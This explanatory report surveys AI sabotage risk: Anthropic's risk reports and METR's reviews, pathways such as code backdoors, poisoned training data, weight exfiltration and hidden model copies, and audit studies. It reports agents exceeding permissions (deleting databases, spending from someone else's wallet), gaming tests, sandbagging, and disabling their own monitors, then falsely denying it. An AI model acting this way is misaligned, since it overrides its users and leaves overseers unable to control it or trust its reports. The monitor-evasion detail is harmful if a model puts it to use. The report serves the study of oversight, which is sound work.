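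Besides the usual checks on logs and code, researchers often watch the model's commands as it works. Anthropic argues that these checks need to catch only a small share of attempts, because one discovery would start a search for the others, and people could reverse most of the damage if they found it reasonably quickly. This argument is persuasive for a model that tampers often. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, a model that makes twenty attempts has about a 12% chance of escaping notice, while one that makes only three has about a 73% chance. Anthropic responds that Opus 4.6 isn't good enough at choosing the few moments when tampering would matter. It also concedes that monitoring works less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code.

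### Flaws left in code or data for later models

The coding agent that skipped long transcripts left a flaw in the program that graded its successor. A model could do something similar on purpose by adding a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a later model could use to switch off monitoring or steal data. The backdoor would harm the company first, and then its customers and the public if the later model used it to escape control.

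A backdoor is useful only if staff overlook it, a later model can easily find it, and it adds a lot to the weaknesses already in the code. If only a vastly more capable model could find it, that model could probably break in without help. Humans review code changes, and a Claude model checks whether each change matches its description. Automatic tests check for broken security rules, such as a connection between two machines that should not communicate. If all of these missed the backdoor, network monitoring might still detect its use. Research code gets less consistent review than the code that runs the company's infrastructure.

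Models also write and edit training data, so one could slip in examples that teach its successor to pursue some aim whenever it meets a particular trigger. The successor's users would bear the harm, possibly long after the first model had gone out of use, and developers might struggle to remove the inherited aim. The first model would have to add enough examples to have an effect without adding so many that they attract attention, and no single example could look damning. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all, and staff check samples by hand. People could also notice the problem when they audit the successor.

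In February Anthropic thought that ordinary training on clean data would outweigh very subtle poisoning. METR initially objected that Anthropic had not explained why, but dropped the point after Anthropic revised its report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, identifies easier targets. Data for training automated monitors is usually checked less strictly than other data, and a model could tamper with a small part of any dataset after the filters had run. A model could also put a secret signal into the requests for artificial training data, then recognise the signal when it answered those requests. Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could do this without revealing it in its reasoning.

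### Escape from the company, or unsanctioned running inside it

A model could copy its weights, or another model's, to an outside computer and keep them running there, though it would have to buy or steal the computing power. It could then act without monitoring, exposing the public to whatever it did. Even an escaped model that achieved nothing might do harm, because criminals could find it easier to steal the weights from its new server than from Anthropic.

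To escape, a model would have to take a few highly suspicious actions. The model's files are enormous, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, and employees watch for jobs that send out unusual amounts of it. Anthropic also considers the stakes low for a model like Opus 4.6, which might run out of money or break down after escaping. It suggests that the warning from catching a model in the act might outweigh the damage from a successful escape. This view was reasonable for a model that had trouble managing long projects alone, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at them.

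A model could also run an extra copy of itself, with fewer safeguards, on the company's own computers. This resembles the hidden operation that Ajeya Cotra expects agents to be capable of by early 2027. The copy could then attempt every other kind of sabotage, harming the company first and later anyone who relied on the models it had tampered with.

A single success could be serious, and Anthropic rates its monitoring as only a weak protection against one. The company relies partly on the scarcity of chips that can run large models. These chips are so valuable that many employees would have reason to investigate unexplained use, and some would notice a large volume of unusual requests to the company's models. A copy that kept running for months would also have to evade safeguards designed after it started.

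A model might start such a copy without a hostile aim. In April Anthropic considered it somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would do so just to get around a missing permission or a limit on how many requests it could make. Anthropic had no evidence that the copy would then do anything harmful.

### Damage at other AI developers and in governments

Other companies that build advanced AI may use Claude too, and the model could damage their research in the same ways. The other company and its users would bear the harm, and its staff would have the best chance of noticing inexplicable actions or incriminating reasoning, because Anthropic is much less able to monitor activity there. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing ones. Privacy limits enforcement, but Anthropic expects the rule to prevent at least large, long-running projects. METR wanted Anthropic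 to reconsider its verdict if another major developer started using Claude at scale, since that developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included this condition in its 2025 assessment.

A model that prepares briefings for government ministers might repeatedly leave out evidence for restricting AI, and so nudge policy towards its own interests. One slanted briefing rarely decides a policy, so the model would have to mislead officials and their advisers many times without getting caught. An official might notice a strange recommendation or read the model's reasoning.

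Anthropic thinks such sabotage is unlikely, mainly because it found no consistent motive in Opus 4.6 and because governments adopt new technology cautiously. That caution may not last. Anthropic also acknowledges that a hostile country could plant a trigger in the model, and that this would be harder to find before release because Anthropic has limited insight into how governments use the model.

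METR's reservations are about poor research work, poisoned data and slanted government advice. Anthropic's strongest reassurance on all three is that its audit found no motive, but METR did not think the audit was sensitive enough to provide that reassurance.

### Four claims behind "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic supported this verdict on Opus 4.6 with four claims. The first is that its training methods are unlikely to give a model a coherent, dangerous goal. The second is that an audit found no such goal, and the third is that the model could not have hidden one from the audit. The fourth is that even a model with such a goal would find it very hard to carry out an ambitious plan under the existing safeguards. Anthropic regards none of the first three as sufficient to rule out a dangerous goal. METR, which saw the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions,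 found significant problems in the reasoning for every claim except the second.

Anthropic's evidence about training includes experience with Opus 4.5, a similar model that many people had used without reporting signs of a hidden goal. Anthropic also looked for training tasks that rewarded the pursuit of power. Opus 4.5 read the details of each task and scored it from 0 to 100, and no task scored above 18. Finally, Anthropic had found it difficult to produce a coherent, secretive model even when it tried. Models that researchers trained to misbehave mostly did so inconsistently, or confessed when pressed.

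METR thought the two Opus models differed too much for the older one to give strong assurance about the newer one. It also advised using several AI models for checks such as the scan of training tasks, because a single model might miss something important or collude. The confessions are somewhat reassuring, but they came mainly from models weaker than Opus 4.6.

The audit combined artificial scenarios, records of real use and several person-weeks of studying the model's internal activity. It found that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials aggressively and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic explained these as overeager attempts to finish assigned tasks. METR agreed that the audit had found no evidence of a dangerous coherent goal, but complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as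 evidence of one. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, although METR warned that its comparison was not rigorous.

A clean audit is reassuring only if the model couldn't have fooled the auditors. Anthropic points out that Opus 4.6 was careless, getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, so it would probably have revealed a secret by mistake. Anthropic also tested the model in SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Auditors had also found the problem in most of the models that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned.

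METR marked this claim "Uncertain", though it at least mostly agreed with the other three. It gave little weight to many of the artificial scenarios because it expected the model to recognise them as tests. Anthropic had made the flaw hard to find in only one of its exercises with misaligned models. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undiscovered errors.

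The fourth claim is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans. When it could not write out its reasoning, it solved about half of the maths problems that take a person two to three minutes, which is far less thinking than a complex plot would need. To judge how well it could do longer work, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, with better tools, the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. METR noted that five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of the February risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 had these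 limits, although its early tests suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor without writing out any reasoning.

The safeguards were modest. In Anthropic's main internal coding tool, an AI monitor checked at least a tenth of the model's commands and code edits for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and another model filtered out common false alarms. Most employees let the tool make code changes without asking them first. For customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on people to report strange behaviour. METR recommended checking close to 100% of internal coding work.

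Anthropic thought modest safeguards were enough because a few clear detections would lead it to restrict or retrain the model. It also expected the safeguards to deal with rarer problems. Most of its evidence concerned a goal that Opus 4.6 would pursue consistently, and it assumed that the model might also have undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

### How the verdict changed from October 2025 to April 2026

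Anthropic (2025) published the first assessment of this kind in October 2025, as a trial run with Claude Opus 4. The blog post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* welcomed it as the first example from a model developer of something like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, which did not surprise the post's author at all.

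At that time, the argument depended heavily on the model's incompetence. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and in SHADE-Arena it could not keep its secret task out of its written reasoning. Anthropic listed nine pathways, including one in which a model leaks confidential information to hurt its developer. Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, but it was also the furthest from a catastrophe, and the February list omitted it.

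METR also agreed with this verdict in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main objection was that a model might pursue a bad goal without reasoning about it in any form a monitor could read. METR also thought that Anthropic underestimated the effect of evaluation awareness and had not explained how it decided that tampering with research or training data would be difficult. METR added that a model could harm safety research by steering a team towards the wrong questions, even if it wrote good code.

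The review also corrected a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on how Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

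By February 2026 the verdict was the same, but Anthropic had to rely more on evidence that the model was well behaved, because Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. METR agreed with the verdict, partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR (2026) acknowledges that it would have been less confident otherwise, and it repeated this after reading Anthropic's revised report.

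Those weeks are good evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often and isn't far more capable than its tests suggest, but poor evidence about backdoors or poisoned data, which might do nothing until a later model arrives. This evidence is also unavailable while only the company's own staff are using a model, which is when Anthropic expects much of the danger to arise.

Mythos Preview made that problem more immediate, because Anthropic gave it only to its own staff and selected customers. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It thought Mythos Preview might manage every task in the pathways if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. The safety case therefore depended on evidence that the model was not inclined to commit sabotage and could not do it secretly.

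Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview harder work and supervised it less, so it could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

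Mythos Preview was also slightly better than earlier models at acting secretly. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. When researchers told it to act only if it was confident, it attempted only one of the tasks and escaped detection in about 35% of those attempts. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a different test, so the 35% may have been a coincidence, or the task may have been unusually easy to judge.

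Anthropic rated how much reassurance it got from each kind of evidence. The comparison below shows its ratings for Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April.

| Pathway | Model appears to lack the motive | Monitoring, or checks on data |
|---|---|---|
| Poor work in safety research | Strong, then moderate | Weak both times |
| Targeted tampering with safety research | Moderate both times | Moderate both times |
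| Backdoors in code | Moderate both times | Moderate both times |
| Poisoned training data | Strong, then moderate | Moderate, then weak |
| Escape from the company | Moderate both times | Moderate, then weak |
| Unsanctioned running inside the company | Moderate, then weak | Weak both times |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Moderate, then not rated | Moderate, then not rated |
| Slanted advice to governments | Strong, then not rated | Weak, then not rated |

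Five of the ratings fell and none rose. Anthropic did not rate the last two pathways in April because the model was not on general release. Neither verdict on the overall risk includes a number, so "higher" could mean slightly higher or several times higher. In 2025 Anthropic explained that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a probability.

The April assessment also weakened the February one's claim that Anthropic did not train its models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a certain way. Anthropic later discovered a technical error that had let the scoring program read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and that had also affected Opus 4.6. It does not know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. This was the second time in under a year that Anthropic had been wrong about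 whether its training might teach a model to keep things out of its reasoning, which is one of the main places its monitors check for sabotage.

Anthropic had also misjudged Mythos Preview when it first gave the model to staff. Early versions took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to cover up what they had done. Later training reduced this, and Anthropic's monitoring found such dishonesty or concealment in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic holds before it deploys agents more widely inside the company, but a day is a short time to find behaviour this rare.

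Anthropic concluded that maintaining its existing precautions would not keep the risk low. If a much more capable model had the same tendencies as Mythos Preview, the risk would be even higher, so the precautions would have to improve faster than before. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk assessment again.

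## The view that failures are accidents which ordinary defences can contain

Most of Anthropic's pathways require a model that misbehaves repeatedly, or at a well-chosen moment, to further some aim. Many researchers and commentators doubt that real failures work like this. They argue that models fail without a plan, either erratically or because they are too eager to finish a job. They also argue that any one failure has to get past backups, access limits, laws and other people before it does lasting damage. The two arguments are independent. If both are right, a misaligned model is like a faulty boiler, which can kill people but which engineers and inspectors know how to manage.

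### Measuring whether a model's errors agree with each other

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic. They gave each model the same task about 30 times and compared the results. If a model keeps making the same mistake, statisticians call the error bias. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, they call it variance. The bookkeeper who moves money into the same private account every month has a bias, while the one with assorted lapses mostly has variance. The study's measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

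error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. A model with a hidden goal should score low on tasks where the goal matters, because its errors would all serve that goal.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

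Harder questions need more thought, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the team split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The team also trained very small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

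Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also cite a survey of 11 people in which one group ranked animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, but this is mostly evidence of how the participants use the two words.

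*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a response from February 2026, objects that the study's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. In the software repairs, a model that passes an automatic test in 27 of 30 attempts has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 90%, although nobody would normally call a model that passes so often incoherent. A model that fails the test every time scores 0. For a single test of this kind, the measure equals the pass rate, so a model becomes more "incoherent" as it improves.

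A larger gap is that the study's tasks had clear right answers, and the team believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error is bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to make up most of the error as models improve, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. Their results therefore give little reassurance about the coding agent that gave full marks to every long transcript, since it made the same harmful choice every time even though it had no plan.

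Incoherence may also shrink. Averaging several o4-mini answers to the same science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. An agent can't average actions it takes only once, such as sending an email, but it can draft ten plans before acting on one, or have another agent check its work. Bigger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. A question that is hard for one model is often easy for its successor. The models in this study date from 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents kept up a joint attack on Hugging Face for days.

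Making models more dependable can also increase some risks. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence, and point out that a remedy for the first can worsen the second. A model that invents fewer facts is more useful to its owner, but it would also be better at carrying out a bad plan if it had one.

### What experiments on scheming can prove

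Other sceptics question the evidence that models scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and her admirers were thrilled when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimp, Nim, and analysed the results. Nim's most famous sentence was a 16-sign plea for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

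Summerfield and colleagues think AI safety researchers risk the same mistakes, because many already expect to find scheming and because striking anecdotes spread more widely than careful counts. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. They seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

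Some experiments also lack a proper comparison. In a well-known study of sandbagging, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which shows that the model follows instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

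They suggest a simple check for claims that models resist shutdown. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts about as often as between finishing its maths problems and shutting down, confusion over conflicting instructions explains the shutdown result, and there is no need to assume the model was resisting.

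Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They do not claim that it is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Their objections are strongest against experiments that supply the motive and block the honest options, and weaker against misbehaviour that nobody staged. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and engaged in some form of deception. However, the list can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't count the jobs that went well.

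The same argument about language resumed after the Hugging Face attack. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy. She thinks such words distract people from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) describes attacks like this as "leaks, not heists", since a leak needs pressure and a hole but no intention. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, stresses that OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and had left its cyber safeguards off.

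In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton criticises people who played the attack down, and calls it the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack. Olson and Shipper are right that people chose to run those agents with weak safeguards. But the agents still broke into another company, and that company would have been no better off if the agents had lacked anything we would call a motive.

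### Why one failure might not spread

The second argument starts from how slowly societies adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, humanlike agent and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

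In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, each of which takes time. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, the first users adopt them, and later everyone else changes how they work. He notes a "big gap between models and products", since a good test score does not make a product useful. A course summary from Aalborg University describes the resulting view that AI's effects unfold over decades and existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

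On misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations don't normally hand important decisions to untested systems. An AI has to do well in minor jobs first, and one that takes orders absurdly literally would fail there. Its owners can also restrict its access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, none of which requires knowing the model's real goals. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a failure and recover from it.

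Promoting a model gradually works well when its faults show up in minor jobs, but badly when its misalignment depends on context, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where a machine earns promotion by behaving well and later turns against its operators. Slow adoption by customers also gives little protection inside AI companies, where staff can immediately use a new model to develop its successor.

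*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects to concluding from this that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies. A gradual start is compatible with both views, so the early years of adoption can't show which is right.

The quality of any single model can't settle whether this view is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had moved some readers towards their view. By the same logic, an impressive attack by AI agents doesn't refute the view, but repeated failures of ordinary defences to limit the damage would count against it.

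Law is one of those defences, but it is currently uneven. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and that the company refused to answer two members of Congress who asked about similar cases. People who hold the view need not accept this unevenness. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI does now.

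Insurance could help because an insurer can require separate backups or human approval before it covers a company's agents. But the insurer must first estimate the losses, which is hard because businesses have used autonomous agents for only a few years. Insurers also do best when their customers have accidents at different times. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single flaw could produce all their claims at once.

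### Deleted databases, unwanted posts and someone else's wallet

So far, ordinary measures have contained many of the harms caused by agents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and told him that he couldn't restore it, but an ordinary rollback recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

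A year later, several developers complained that a newer model had deleted files and entire working databases without their consent, despite OpenAI's earlier warnings about such risks (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). In such a case, a business loses an afternoon if it has a recent backup that the agent can't reach, but might lose years of records if it doesn't, whatever the agent's motive.

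OpenAI's agents also left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The direct damage was small because hardly anyone used the wiki. The same number of posts on a busy medical forum would have been a serious nuisance and perhaps dangerous.

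After that episode, OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour systematically. It published its first six cases on 16 September. All came from training or evaluation, and they included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the company doubts the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

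By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that OpenAI rated critical. An agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had blocked its request. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training could have encouraged the model to do it again.

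In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test. It found publicly available details of a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. It had questioned whether this was allowed, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

Neither agent needed a long-term goal to do this. Each sought something for its current task and found a justification for bypassing an obstacle, as the accident view predicts. OpenAI's remedies were also fairly ordinary. It cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, tightened its security controls and extended its monitoring. However, both models recognised that their actions might be wrong and continued, so these were not honest mistakes.

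### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases that fit the accident view less well. In the first, on 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second, on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the code would match a reference version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

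Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task when it should stop or ask, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and had seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not place the two incidents in its most severe category.

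Over-persistence explains the edits fairly well, since each agent had a mundane, work-related reason for them. It explains the false denial less well, although an agent that had lost track of a long series of changes could be wrong without lying. OpenAI could test this explanation with the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. It could give many agents the same job, with a monitor in the way of some and an equally awkward component unrelated to oversight in the way of others. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be the likelier explanation, but if they removed monitors more often, OpenAI would have a much worse problem. The company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

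The word "benign" describes a possible motive, not the consequences. With the alerts off, the security team would have missed either an accident or an attack. Developers also deliberately train agents to be persistent, because customers don't want an agent that gives up. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that persistence "can amplify misalignment".

Better training seems to help. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra still removed its monitor in October, and a company could cancel out the improvement by giving its agents twice as much work.

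### Defences that work at human speed

Many of society's defences depend on someone having time to react. A bank can query a suspicious transfer, and a manager can call an employee before the damage spreads. Agents leave much less time. According to Every, the Hugging Face attack involved roughly 17,600 agent actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, agents starting at 6 p.m. on a Friday would take about 10,000 actions by 8 a.m. on Monday.

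Narayanan and Kapoor's favoured measures can be automated too, and some already work at this speed. A database that blocks deletions from an agent's account, a spending limit and a sandbox with no internet connection all work without anyone on duty. Such barriers are the strongest part of the case for ordinary defences because they work equally well whether the agent is clumsy or scheming.

Ordinary defences have to stay out of the agent's reach, however. OpenAI concluded in its report on the July attack that security controls must be "independent of one another", so that losing one does not mean losing the rest. Less than three months later, the company's coding agents still had enough access to switch off the alerts and monitors meant to watch them.

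## Can a model hide a goal from the people who check it?

The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring left enough evidence for the company to work out what they had done. A model with a hidden goal would try to leave none, and all three views depend on how well it could do that. People who fear a takeover expect a dangerous model to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so they learn little from a clean record if hiding is easy. Anthropic's low estimate of the risk of sabotage relies heavily on audits that found no motive, which is reassuring only if the audits would have found one. People who expect accidents depend least on whether a model can hide its goal, because a spending limit works whatever that goal is. But their advice to try models in minor jobs first assumes that faults will show up there.

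Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit then finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if the audit would catch such a goal nine times in ten, but only to about 8% if it would catch it one time in five. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how often audits succeed.

### Planting a goal and asking others to find it

Researchers usually test this by giving a model a secret aim, then asking people who don't know the aim to investigate. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers and has some systematic biases. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden aim.

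This result was encouraging, but all four teams investigated the same model, which had a hidden goal. The game couldn't measure how often they would have reported a hidden goal in a model without one.

Games like this are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to examine the model's internal activity. The paper reports that this investigator solved the game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

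Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts.

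The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model, even when the hidden behaviour was the same. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the group of models easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model would resemble if it developed a hidden goal by itself, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every audit tool on many kinds of model.

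Tools for examining internal activity gave mixed results. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, but in 8 of 16 with a tool that showed which concepts were active inside the model. Another tool, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

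Many of these audits may succeed because the models readily disclose what the auditors are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. An auditor who could only converse with a model identified its bias more often when the model put that bias into words more readily (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 is perfect). A model that had an aim but seldom expressed it would probably be harder to catch than most of the models in these experiments.

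### How Anthropic's own audits performed

Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher who normally takes part in Anthropic's audits had two hours to judge all five. He identified every one correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

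By itself, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging scores and summarizing thousands of transcripts obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

Good behaviour can mislead an auditor. In one case, someone pressed a saboteur model to release another AI system without permission. The model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, considered that the request might be a test, and refused. A well-behaved model would also have refused, so only the written reasoning revealed the hidden goal.

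By April 2026 Anthropic had conducted four exercises of this general kind, and in the latest one its audit failed to detect the model's misalignment. Researchers had trained the model to put bugs into code in circumstances that could plausibly arise in real use, but the audit never created those circumstances. Anthropic's monitoring did recognise the harmful behaviour, and its screening tools flagged the data used to train the model. This is a good reason to have several layers of oversight. It also means that an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence against misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, as Anthropic acknowledges.

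### When innocent models and honest work look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It involved two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, a behavior called sandbagging. The remaining three were harmless but designed to look suspicious, and might have odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

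In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. A tool that looked for internal signs of deception flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless models' odd behavior also triggered it.

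The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after it was given a single correct example. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, since a correct example could also raise a harmless model's scores.

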